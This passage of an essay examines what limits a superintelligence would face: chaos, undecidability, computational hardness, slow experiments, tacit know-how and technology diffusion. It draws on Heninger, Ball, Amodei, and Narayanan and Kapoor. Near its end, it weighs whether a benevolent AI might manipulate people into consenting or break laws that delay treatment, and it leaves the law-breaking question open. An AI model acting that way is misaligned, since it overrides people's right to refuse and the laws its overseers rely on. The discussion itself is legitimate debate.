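Forecast length grows only logarithmically with measurement precision, so better measurement extends a forecast surprisingly little. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds (ln 1,000)/λ to the forecast, which is about the time the error takes to double ten times. That is about ten more days if the error doubles every day, or ten more seconds if it doubles every second.

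Heninger (2023) analyses a simplified pinball table. Three disks of radius R = 2 centimetres stand in a triangle, separated by gaps of L = 5 centimetres, and the ball bounces between them without friction. A ball that arrives slightly off course hits the curved edge at a slightly different angle, and the bounce doubles the difference in angle. By the next disk, the error in the ball's position has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R, which is 5.

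A player who could aim to within a tenth of a millimetre could plan about three bounces. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball much more precisely than the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres. After 12 bounces, an error of that size grows 244 million times, to 2.4 centimetres, so a ball aimed at the centre of a disk could miss the disk. Improving the player's aim a millionfold, to this limit, adds fewer than nine bounces, and greater intelligence cannot add more.

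Weather is the best-known case. Heninger and Johnson write that forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days are worse than a guess from the local climate records. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that better measurement can extend a forecast only up to a limit, whereas the formula above implies that it could always extend the forecast, if only slowly. His reason was that errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow much faster than errors in large storms, and then spread to the larger features.

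In a simple model of turbulence, errors spread from small features to ones twice as large, and each step takes about 63% as long as the next. If the last step, to the largest weather systems, takes five days, the step before it takes 3.1 days, the one before that 2.0 days, and so on. The steps add up to at most 13.5 days, however tiny the first error is. This kind of reasoning is behind the common view that nobody can forecast the weather in detail more than about two weeks ahead.

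Machine learning has improved forecasts within that period. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a machine-learning model alongside its physics-based one, and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim tested the two-week limit itself in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025). They searched for the starting conditions that would have given GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, its best forecasts for 2020. With these, GraphCast's average error at ten days fell by 86%, and its forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days.

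Vonich and Hakim found the starting conditions by looking at the weather that followed, so this was not a real forecast. When they gave the same conditions to a second model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by 21% at most, so compensating for GraphCast's own faults probably accounts for much of the improvement. Other researchers have found that machine-learning models can miss the rapid growth of very small errors, which would make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. The two-week limit is less certain than it used to be, but the experiment does not show how anyone could measure today's atmosphere well enough to forecast further ahead.

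Even if the limit were much longer, a superintelligence could not tell you whether it will rain on your birthday ten years from now. It could still predict averages, such as how much rain usually falls in that month. Heninger and Johnson accept that people can predict the statistics of simple chaotic systems and that a superintelligence might predict them better. They add that in more complicated systems the statistics may also shift unpredictably.

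### Steering without predicting

Heninger concludes that chaos limits how skilful any player can be, because you can't plan a consistently successful strategy for a system you can't predict. His own description of professional pinball counts against this. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper, then send it up a high-scoring ramp that returns it to them, so that it spends as little time as possible in the part of the table where it is unpredictable.

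Readers made this objection forcefully on the forum LessWrong, where Heninger's piece is titled *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. One quotes the essayist Gwern's remark that professionals can go days without losing a ball and that tiredness is their main limit. If that is right, the 12-bounce theorem, though true, has almost no bearing on how well anyone can play.

Frequent correction makes this possible. Suppose a player could nudge the ball after every bounce and put it within a millimetre of the intended path. The error would grow to about 5 millimetres by the next bounce, when the player would correct it again. The player would only need to predict one bounce ahead, so the ball could go round for ever, even though nobody could have predicted at the start exactly where it would be after 12 uncorrected bounces.

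Engineers already control unstable systems in this way. The hot plasma in a fusion reactor would escape within milliseconds if left alone, so fast electronics keep adjusting the magnetic field that holds it. These controllers are not particularly intelligent, but speed of response, accuracy of prediction and strength of intervention can partly replace one another, so a fast controller can work with crude predictions. Some systems can be stabilized without any measurements. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, two rods joined end to end, which swings chaotically but stays upright if its support vibrates fast enough.

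Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* identify several limits on steering a chaotic system. A controller has to keep correcting the system, because it soon drifts away from any plan once the corrections stop. The controller still needs to predict what its next intervention will do. Other people or machines may also push the system in a different direction, and if they react faster, they can cancel the controller's small push before its effect grows.

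These limits are severe for the weather. If a butterfly can cause a hurricane, another may be able to prevent one, but picking the right butterfly would require knowing the state of the atmosphere in impossible detail. A superintelligence would more plausibly intervene later and with more force, or protect people without touching the storm. One commenter on the pinball piece suggests changing tax and insurance rules decades in advance, so that fewer people live on exposed coasts. That plan doesn't require a forecast of any particular hurricane.

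Medicine looks more like controlling the fusion reactor than forecasting the weather. A doctor does not need to know which cell will turn cancerous in 2060 if someone can find and remove the tumour while it is small. Healthy bodies also correct many of their own errors, for example by regulating temperature and repairing DNA. The clinic that repairs accumulated damage every few years would work by repeated correction too. Chaos would be a serious objection to it only if some kinds of damage spread faster than anyone could detect and treat them.

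Heninger and Johnson also think chaos makes some human behaviour unpredictable, and could make it far harder to simulate a brain. If a neuron amplifies tiny disturbances, a simulation may have to represent its proteins, or even its atoms. This makes it difficult to reproduce exactly what a particular person would do next. But a person with slightly different random noise in their neurons would presumably still be the same person, so a simulation may not need that accuracy.

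One reply is that an AI could far surpass humanity without being omniscient. An AI that matched ten trillion unusually clever and conscientious people, each working at a hundred times human speed, could not forecast next year's weather, but it would plainly be far more capable than humanity. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos proves too much, since it would equally show that people can't make plans. How far an AI could surpass people depends on how much regularity they have yet to find, and chaos theory can't settle that for the world as a whole.

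### What no program can decide

Mathematics sets a different kind of limit, because some questions have definite answers that no general method can find. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose such a program, H, existed. You could then write another program, D, which uses H to check whether a given program stops when it receives its own code as input. If the result is yes, D runs for ever, and if it is no, D stops. When D is given its own code, it does the opposite of what H determined, so H is wrong about D and can't exist.

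The Busy Beaver numbers show that the difficulty arises even for small machines. A Turing machine is a very simple computer, and BB(n) is the largest number of steps that one with n states can take before stopping, ignoring those that never stop. If you knew BB(n), you could decide whether any n-state machine stops by running it for that many steps. BB(5) is 47,176,870. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, reports that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot settle the value of BB(230). Ten years earlier, he and Adam Yedidia had shown this only for 8,000 states.

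If those axioms are consistent, a superintelligence reasoning from them could not work out BB(230) either. But it is hard to think of a practical goal that depends on the answer. Turing's theorem rules out a general method for deciding whether any given program stops, but software engineers can already prove that many particular programs do. A superintelligence that wanted reliable medical software could write it in a form that makes such a proof easy.

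### Problems that take too long

Other problems have a general method, but it takes far too long. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes to choose from, and each extra city multiplies the number. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can *check* that quickly. A version of the salesman's problem is among the hardest in NP, and any problem at least as hard as these is called "NP-hard". Most experts believe that no fast general method exists for the hardest problems in NP, but nobody has proved it.

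If a method takes 2ⁿ steps, making the computer a million times faster only adds about 20 to the largest n it can handle. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, the engineer Keith Adams (2026) argues from facts like this one that hard problems limit any mind, however clever. He also argues that "intelligence" has no agreed technical definition, whereas there are theorems about hardness.

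Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that such results usually concern the worst case, which people rarely have to solve exactly. Programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. People can often simplify the problem as well. For example, a warehouse robot that struggles to recognise its surroundings can follow barcodes on the floor.

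Protein folding shows how the argument from hardness can go wrong. The writer Ramez Naam cited the difficulty of computing how proteins fold as a reason to doubt that AI would advance explosively, and some versions of the problem are exponentially hard. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later predicted the structures of many natural proteins accurately without solving the general problem. This isn't too surprising, since cells fold their proteins quickly and evolution has presumably favoured proteins that fold reliably.

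Gwern also quotes Aaronson's point that computational hardness limits human brains as well as computers. To outperform people, a machine only needs better shortcuts than theirs. So although hardness can show that a superintelligence would fail at a task, it can't show that people are already close to the best possible performance.

Approximation has its own limits. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems it is NP-hard to guarantee even a slightly better approximation than the best known methods give. Suppose you want to split a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number. If P and NP differ, the new result means that no fast method can guarantee more. A fast method could still do better on most of the networks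 people care about.

Adams's argument is stronger for cryptography, because designers of codes deliberately choose problems that they expect to be hard in typical cases as well as the worst one. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, suggested that AI was bringing most of the good consequences of a world where P equals NP while codes remained secure. *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in claiming that complexity theory offers no practical insight into the bounds on AI. An unbreakable code would be a practical bound, although for most codes the claim that they are unbreakable rests on an unproved assumption.

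### Proved limits and supposed ones

Results from the autumn of 2026 show how much depends on whether anyone has proved a limit. *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (Root.cz, 2026) reports that on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof, found by AI, that VP ≠ VNP. Leslie Valiant had conjectured this in 1979 as an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc.

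Larger tables follow the same pattern with many more terms. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that a 13-by-13 table gives more than six billion terms. Students learn a shortcut for the determinant that needs only about 700 multiplications at that size. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

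No superintelligence will find a way round this theorem, but it rules out only a fast exact calculation of the permanent, and a user may not need an exact answer. If none of the numbers in the matrix is negative, a randomised method that Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda published in 2001 can efficiently approximate the permanent as closely as you like.

Other supposed limits turned out to be false. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and researchers had improved on it so little that many assumed no method could lower the exponent below 2. They also assumed that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points on a map required an exponent of at least 3. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions with methods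 that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps.

Anthropic's model Claude discovered the central algorithm, and the two computer scientists simplified and strengthened it. Researchers had already shown how to convert both problems into a question about triangles in networks, and they took this as evidence that the triangle question was hard, since a fast algorithm for it would also speed up the other two. Claude found a fast algorithm by adapting a 1982 method for multiplying tables of numbers so that it skips the work for entries that aren't needed. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other multiplication methods and failed.

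The gains are tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent reduces the work for 3SUM by less than 2%, before counting the algorithm's overheads, which could easily outweigh the saving. Halving the work would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Later methods may do better.

An even more central assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was refuted later in October. It held that 3SAT, a standard puzzle about satisfying many logical conditions at once, takes a number of steps exponential in the number of variables, n. Aaronson describes OpenAI's new method as taking roughly exp(n/√log n) steps, and Anthropic's model found a nearly identical refutation, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę*. Earlier methods took about 1.31ⁿ steps. If we ignore constant factors, the new method becomes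 faster only at around a million variables, when both would need more than 10¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ steps.

It is risky to rest a claim about superintelligence on an unproved limit. Decades of failed attempts are evidence that a problem is hard, but they also reflect the abilities of the people who tried, and a more able mathematician may succeed. But breaking a theoretical barrier need not give anyone a useful new ability. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October.

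Occasionally a result shows exactly how much improvement is possible. Multiplying two n-by-n tables takes about n³ steps by the method taught in school, and since 1969 researchers had reduced the exponent to just under 2.372. Root.cz reports that OpenAI's models reduced it to 2.25 in November and proved that no method built from ordinary arithmetic can do better. People had therefore already covered about five-sixths of the distance from 3 to the best possible exponent. Hardly any practical task has a limit that anyone can calculate this exactly.

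### What the limits leave open

Genewein and colleagues sort the limits on a superintelligence into six kinds. The table applies each of them to a treatment for ageing.

| Kind of limit | What it rules out | What it means for ageing |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Signals faster than light, or unlimited computing in a finite space | Very little, at the scale of a human body |
| Real time | Speeding up experiments that no simulation can replace | Could determine how long a treatment takes to develop |
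| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter, and the instant construction of others | Repairs need time, energy and access to the cells |
| Ignorance, measurement and control | Complete knowledge of the present, or perfect control of the future | Favours repeated check-ups over a single perfect plan |
| Complexity | Fast, exact answers to the hardest cases of some problems | Matters only if a treatment depends on such an answer |
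| Logic | A method that answers every mathematical question | No known bearing |

Time and measurement seem the most likely of these limits to matter. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued that the only way to learn the result of some processes is to let them run, and parts of biology may be like this. A treatment also can't restore information that no longer exists anywhere, which is a greater problem for reviving the dead than for keeping the living healthy. But neither point shows that ageing can't be controlled, since nobody knows which experiments a superintelligence would need or how much damage it would have to reverse.

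The six kinds of limit can rule out some claims, such as a promise to forecast the weather in London on a named day next year. But they do not easily settle questions about ageing. Genewein and colleagues say the same of simulating a whole human brain and of restoring the pre-industrial climate and biodiversity.

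## What slows the step from knowing to doing

Most of what people hope for from a superintelligence is physically and computationally possible, but it could still come slowly because projects need more than thinking. Developing a new drug, for example, also requires time for cells to grow, patients who volunteer, a factory and a regulator's approval. This is the strongest argument for expecting modest gains.

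### Intelligence without knowledge

Dean Ball bases this case on a definition of intelligence as the ability to extract patterns from data. Given the same observations, a more intelligent mind finds better-fitting patterns or finds them sooner, and it needs fewer observations to do so. But it still needs data, so intelligence is not the same as knowledge. Ball thinks Aristotle was surely more intelligent than he is, but he is confident that he would beat Aristotle on a biology exam. He also doubts that a baby with an IQ of 1,000, raised by Aristotle in ancient Greece, would grow up to invent all of modern science.

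Ball argues that the child couldn't just work it out because first principles explain only so much. He relies on Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if nobody can learn its result in fewer steps than the process itself takes. Ball imagines a dry, mountainous planet that will soon gain an atmosphere and rain. A superintelligence gets a map and has to mark exactly where every river, lake and ocean will be in 50 years. According to Ball, no calculation could produce the answer before the 50 years are up.

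The river example is weaker than the principle it illustrates. Irreducibility concerns the number of steps, and a computer that imitates a process step by step can still finish first if its steps are quicker. Forecasters' computers, for example, calculate tomorrow's weather well before tomorrow. An exact map of the rivers is out of reach mainly because nobody could measure the hardness of every rock and because the process is chaotic. A good approximate map is fairly easy to make, since water runs downhill and hydrologists already work out drainage from elevation maps. Ball excludes approximate answers, but an approximate map would be good enough for someone deciding where to build a city.

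A reader replying to Ball's essay also points out that this kind of exact prediction is far harder than doing all the work in an economy. People build the extremely complicated equipment that prints advanced chips without being able to predict the behavior of rivers. Irreducibility, like computational hardness, limits people as much as it limits machines.

The rest of Ball's argument doesn't depend on the rivers. People mostly improve their models of the world by trying things out, as scientists do with experiments and businesses do with start-ups. Both take time and often a lot of money, and Ball holds that no amount of intelligence removes the need for them. He still sees a use for AI in science. He wants automated laboratories that can run thousands of experiments in parallel, because AI will supply many more good predictions, and these are worth little until someone checks them.

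Ball is arguing against the fear that an AI could seize control of the world, and some of the obstacles he describes matter less to a benevolent system, such as knowledge that people deliberately hide and procedures with built-in human oversight. A hospital that would resist an intruder might open its records to a system it had good reason to trust. But a benevolent system would need experiments as much as a hostile one would.

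### What a falling apple could reveal

Ball contrasts his view with Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim, as Ball reports it, that a superintelligence could infer relativity from a few still frames of a falling apple. The claim comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message*, which makes it more carefully. In the story, very intelligent people receive pictures from another universe, have years to study each one, and learn a startling amount about the senders' physics. Yudkowsky comments that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, as one hypothesis under consideration, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory.

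If the frames are a thirtieth of a second apart and each pixel covers a millimetre, gravity makes the apple fall 9.8 × (1/30)² metres further in the second interval than in the first. That is about 11 millimetres, or 11 pixels, so three frames are enough to notice that the apple is speeding up. But some constant acceleration fits any three positions, so testing whether the acceleration is constant requires a fourth frame.

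The frames give no evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory, because both theories predict the same pictures. Near the Earth's surface, relativity corrects Newton's theory by roughly GM/rc², or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, where G is the gravitational constant, M and r are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. Over a fall of one metre, the difference is less than a nanometre, about a million times smaller than a pixel. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two theories after an observation are the odds before it, multiplied by how much better one theory predicted what happened. That multiplier is 1 here, so the reasoner must find relativity as plausible compared with Newton's theory after the third frame as it did before the first.

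An ideal reasoner could do this. In one standard formal model, it begins with every theory that a computer program can express and gives each a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits. It has "considered" general relativity before it sees any data, so Yudkowsky's claim is true of it, but almost trivially. No physical computer can work this way. There are about 10⁹⁰ programs of up to 300 bits (less than 40 characters of text), more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

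For the claim to hold for a machine that someone could build, the machine would need a shortcut to the right theory. Einstein had several, because mathematicians had already worked out the geometry of curved space, physicists had a theory of light, and careful experiments had shown that different materials fall at the same rate. He then needed remarkably little new data, which gives Yudkowsky some support. Genewein and colleagues ask what would happen if developers trained a modern AI model on the usual amount of text, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model would work out general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. Nobody has run the experiment, and their judgement is about today's training methods, so it doesn't rule out that another kind of mind could do it.

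A real superintelligence would start with the whole scientific literature, so the apple example has no bearing on medicine. Its progress would depend on how many discoveries are already implicit in existing data, which probably differs a lot between fields. There may be few in particle physics. Dario Amodei, who trained as a scientist, observes that particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. A superintelligence might not do much better unless it got a bigger accelerator built sooner.

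### The arithmetic of waiting

The remark about accelerators comes from Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which borrows from economics. Economists ask how much more a business would produce with one more unit of some input, such as labour, while everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by considering how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon.

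He lists five things that can limit those returns. The outside world moves at its own speed, data may be lacking, some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict, people impose constraints through laws and habits, and physical laws are absolute. The first of these is the easiest to put into numbers. If thinking takes up a share p of a project's time, and it becomes s times faster, the project as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

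S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. A ten-year project might involve nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments. If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the nine years shrink to just over three days. The year of waiting doesn't shrink, so the whole project goes only 9.9 times faster. The table gives the overall speed-up for other cases.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Instant thinking |
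|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

If half of a project's time is spent waiting, a mind that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person would finish it almost as soon as one that thinks infinitely fast. This is the most precise form of the sceptics' argument. But it assumes that faster thinkers would run the same experiments in the same order, and that each would take as long as before, and nobody expects a very good scientist to work that way.

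### Getting more from each experiment

Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a parasite, and each test takes a month. Testing them one at a time would take about 43 years on average. A researcher could instead mix half of the compounds together, test the mixture, and keep halving the group that contains the right one, which would take ten months.

Another plan takes one month. The tester numbers the compounds from 0 to 1,023 in binary, so that each has ten digits, and prepares ten mixtures. The first contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. The tester then tests all ten at once. Reading each success as 1 and each failure as 0 gives the number of the compound that works. Someone with no plan could also finish in a month by running 1,024 separate tests at the same time, so spending more money on tests can sometimes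 substitute for intelligence.

Even the cleverest researcher needs at least ten tests, because a test with two possible results yields at most one bit of information, and it takes ten bits to single out one of 1,024 equally likely candidates. To do better, the researcher must already know that some compounds are likelier than others, or have an instrument that gives more than two possible results. Real problems are also harder, since compounds interact and tests go wrong. People have known about pooled tests for decades, so a superintelligence's advantage would have to come from problems where nobody has yet found an efficient plan.

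The right second experiment often depends on the result of the first. Running every possible branch at once can still save time, but it soon becomes too expensive. Ten yes-or-no steps would require 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 experiments, and twenty would require over a million. The method fails if the second experiment needs something that the first one produces, such as a particular strain of mouse.

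Simulation can remove the wait, but only where the simulation is accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the chess program AlphaZero with self-driving cars. Both improve by practising and learning from the results. AlphaZero took hours to become better than any human player, because the rules of chess let a computer simulate the game perfectly. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because mistakes on real roads can kill people. Genewein and colleagues point out that nobody can simulate a new organism precisely enough, so biology is more like driving than chess. A rough simulation would still be useful. If it correctly rejected nine out of ten bad candidates, the laboratory would have far fewer to test.

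Amodei puts most weight on new instruments and techniques. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery of this kind a year, such as a better microscope or a way of editing genes, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks many more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often, because the same few people tend to make them repeatedly, many began as small projects that nobody thought promising, and most don't depend on one another. The discoveries also seem to come late. Scientists had known of CRISPR since the 1980s, he writes, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

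CRISPR is a less clear example of wasted time. Biologists noticed odd repeated sequences in the DNA of bacteria in the 1980s, but a laboratory demonstrated only in 2007 that these were part of an immune system. Others then had to find out how that system cuts DNA. A superintelligence might have suspected the sequences' function from the first one published, but it would still have needed much of that laboratory work. The example suggests that the delay could have been shorter, though it is hard to say by how much.

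From all this, Amodei guesses that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. By powerful AI he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, which might well qualify as a superintelligence. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. The first is at least as fast on average, but the second leaves less time for experiments, which have a fixed minimum delay. If every discovery takes at least two years from first idea to confirmed result, the first year yields nothing, no matter how many teams are working. Once the two years have passed, any number of results can arrive together.

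Small improvements of different kinds also multiply. In the ten-year project above, suppose the year of waiting consists of ten rounds of experiments, each lasting about five weeks. If better planning reduces the ten rounds to four, and a new instrument halves the length of each, the waiting falls to ten weeks. The project then goes almost 50 times faster instead of ten times. But if the year is a single wait to see whether patients relapse, better planning doesn't shorten it. Researchers would need an early sign that reliably predicts relapse, and validating one also takes time.

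A more effective drug can speed up its own clinical trial because it can be tested on fewer patients. By the usual statistical standards, a trial comparing two groups needs about 16/d² people in each, where d is the size of the drug's effect divided by the natural variation between patients. A drug with d = 0.1 needs 1,600 people per group, and one with d = 1 needs only 16. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. But a smaller trial isn't always shorter. Side effects that take five years to appear take just as long in a small trial, and this problem is extreme for ageing drugs.

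*Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that nobody can be confident there are no ways to speed up or circumvent most of these bottlenecks. That is a fair reason not to treat today's waiting times as permanent, but it doesn't justify expecting a way round any particular bottleneck by a particular date. Even if a bottleneck of this kind remains, it only slows progress. If ending ageing would take ordinary science 300 years, and a superintelligence could make research only ten times faster, it would still happen within 30 years.

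### Know-how that nobody has written down

Finally, Ball argues that much of the world's knowledge isn't on the internet or in any library. The chipmaker TSMC, for example, has information that Taiwanese law forbids anyone to publish. It also has know-how that exists only in the way thousands of people work together, so no single employee possesses it. Ball traces this argument to the economist Friedrich Hayek.

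Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the facts needed to run an economy are scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows something about their own circumstances, such as an idle machine or a ship with room for more cargo. Prices let people use each other's knowledge without collecting it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers everywhere use less, although few know what caused the shortage. A central planner would have to gather all these facts, and many would be out of date before they arrived.

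Part of the problem is that human planners have limited capacity. A superintelligence would have far more. Genewein and colleagues note that an AI chief executive could, almost literally, talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of managers who each pass on a summary. Other parts of the problem would remain. Some experts can't explain what they know, like the fire lieutenant who ordered his crew out of the house without being able to say why. And some facts don't exist until people make a choice. Even a patient may not know how much discomfort they would accept for another year of life until they face the choice.

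People can pass on unwritten skills, mostly by working alongside each other. TSMC now makes advanced chips in Arizona, after bringing experienced staff from Taiwan and training new ones. A superintelligence could presumably learn in a similar way, by watching through cameras, asking questions and practising with robots. It could also rediscover some of the know-how. Narayanan and Kapoor think such learning may have to happen separately in each industry and sometimes in each organisation, partly because companies are reluctant to share sensitive data. That would slow a superintelligence down, but less than it slows people, because its copies could often use what one of them had learned.

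### From a working invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes the invention of new AI methods from innovation, which turns them into useful products, and diffusion, which spreads those products through society. Better methods can arrive suddenly, but innovation and diffusion each have their own limits on how fast they can happen.

Electricity is a historical example of this delay. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electrification barely showed up in productivity statistics. Firms gained little from putting electric power into old factories. The large gains came only when they redesigned the whole building around the production line, trained workers differently and gave them more autonomy. Finding out what worked took a lot of trial and error across many industries.

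A superintelligence would probably shorten part of this delay. It could help work out the best layout for an electric factory, a cognitive task that electric motors could not help with. Replacing thousands of buildings mostly takes money, materials and labour, and would be slow even with perfect plans. We therefore can't infer from the 40 years how long a similar change would take with a superintelligence advising on it, but the delay does show that a useful technology can be available for decades before most of its benefits appear.

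Their evidence on AI itself is more recent but less clear. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those systems were much weaker than today's, and people may have used them little because they weren't very useful. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which seemed accurate in the company's own tests but then missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting the doctors' own diagnoses. A superintelligence would be very unlikely to make that mistake, but hospitals would still need to test its tools before trusting them, and that takes time.

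Some inventions spread more easily than others. Amodei contrasts medicine with nuclear power and supersonic flight, which worked technically but were held back by regulation or misplaced fear. He argues that developing a drug is slow and cumbersome, but that patients generally get it and use it once it exists. Taking a pill requires almost no change in how people live. An invention that requires a city to reorganise its water supply, or a hospital to retrain its staff, is much more like the electric factory.

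Narayanan and Kapoor have refined their position since 2025. In the keynote talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework as correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that recursively improves itself. This exception is important because the arrival of a superintelligence might be such a discontinuity. He adds that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he still expects the main effects of AI to take decades, because so many things have to go right between an increase in capability and its benefits.

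The emphasis changed more strikingly in November 2026, when *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) criticised people who identify a bottleneck and then stop thinking. Someone who hears that AI will cure nearly all diseases may reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but go on to ask what prevents researchers from testing more drugs in simulation and how regulators could work differently. They also criticise people who ignore bottlenecks, and give Amodei's compressed century as an example. That seems unfair to Amodei, who reached his figure by estimating how much experiments and trials would slow progress. The two sides now disagree mainly about how much and how quickly the bottlenecks would ease.

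They may disagree less about how large the eventual change will be than the word "normal" implies. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, argues that gradual effects do not make AI continuous with earlier technologies, because a slow transformation can still be different in kind. Diffusion over 40 years is a strong objection to the claim that a superintelligence could transform medicine in five years, but it does not count against the claim that people born today could live to see medicine transformed.

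### Which bottlenecks would remain

Amodei expects intelligence to run into these constraints at first and then gradually find ways around them, although some will never disappear. The table applies this view to the main bottlenecks.

| Bottleneck | What a superintelligence could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Number of experiments | Choose more informative ones and run them in parallel | The minimum that the missing information requires |
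| Length of experiments | Find early signs that predict the result | Effects that nothing predicts and that take years to appear |
| Missing data | Design better instruments | Time to build them and to take the measurements |
| Unwritten know-how | Question and watch the people who have it, or rediscover it | Time to practise, and facts that depend on people's choices |
| Factories and equipment | Design them better and direct robots to build them | Materials, energy and construction time |
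| Habits and organisations | Redesign the work and advise each person individually | The pace at which people are willing to change |
| Consent and law | Offer better evidence and propose reforms | People's right to refuse |

The bottleneck in the last row differs from the others because a benevolent superintelligence would presumably respect it even when able to bypass it. Amodei assumes the same of an aligned AI.

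It is possible to respect a constraint and still change it. Amodei suggests that AI could improve the science until human trials become cheaper or less necessary, which takes nothing away from anyone. He also suggests that it could help create new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the bureaucracy was for. A new jurisdiction could drop a requirement to send the same form to two offices, since that protects nobody, but its volunteers would need the risks explained to them as much as volunteers anywhere else.

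A system that understood people well enough might be able to talk almost anyone into signing a consent form, but a signature obtained by manipulation isn't consent. A benevolent superintelligence would have to give people accurate information, let them consult people they trust, and accept a refusal. If a patient needs a month to decide, or a parliament needs two years, the system would have to wait, even though it could have predicted the decision on the first day.

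Delaying a treatment that works for a fatal disease also causes deaths every month, and some of the people who die would gladly have risked trying it early. A benevolent system might conclude that a law forbidding them to try it was bad. It could publish its evidence and argue for an exemption, but it is less clear whether the system should ever break the law to save them. Benevolent people disagree about that, so assuming the system is benevolent does not settle how long the delay would last.

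## How much extra ability has bought so far

Machines already outperform people at some tasks, so we can look at what the extra ability achieved and what stopped it from achieving more. The machine may not have been good enough, the task may have left no room for a better result, or the outside world may have limited what it could do. Extra ability has helped most in games and mathematics. It has helped less, or its value is harder to measure, where results depend on other people or on living cells.

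### Chess

Chess ratings predict how players will score against each other. If your rating is D points below your opponent's, your expected share of the points (one for a win, half for a draw) is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

The journalist Timothy Lee put the chess program Stockfish's Elo rating at 3545 and that of Magnus Carlsen, the best human player, at 2839 in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, a sceptical essay published in Understanding AI in late 2023. With a gap of 706 points, Carlsen would be expected to score 1.7 points in 100 games against Stockfish.

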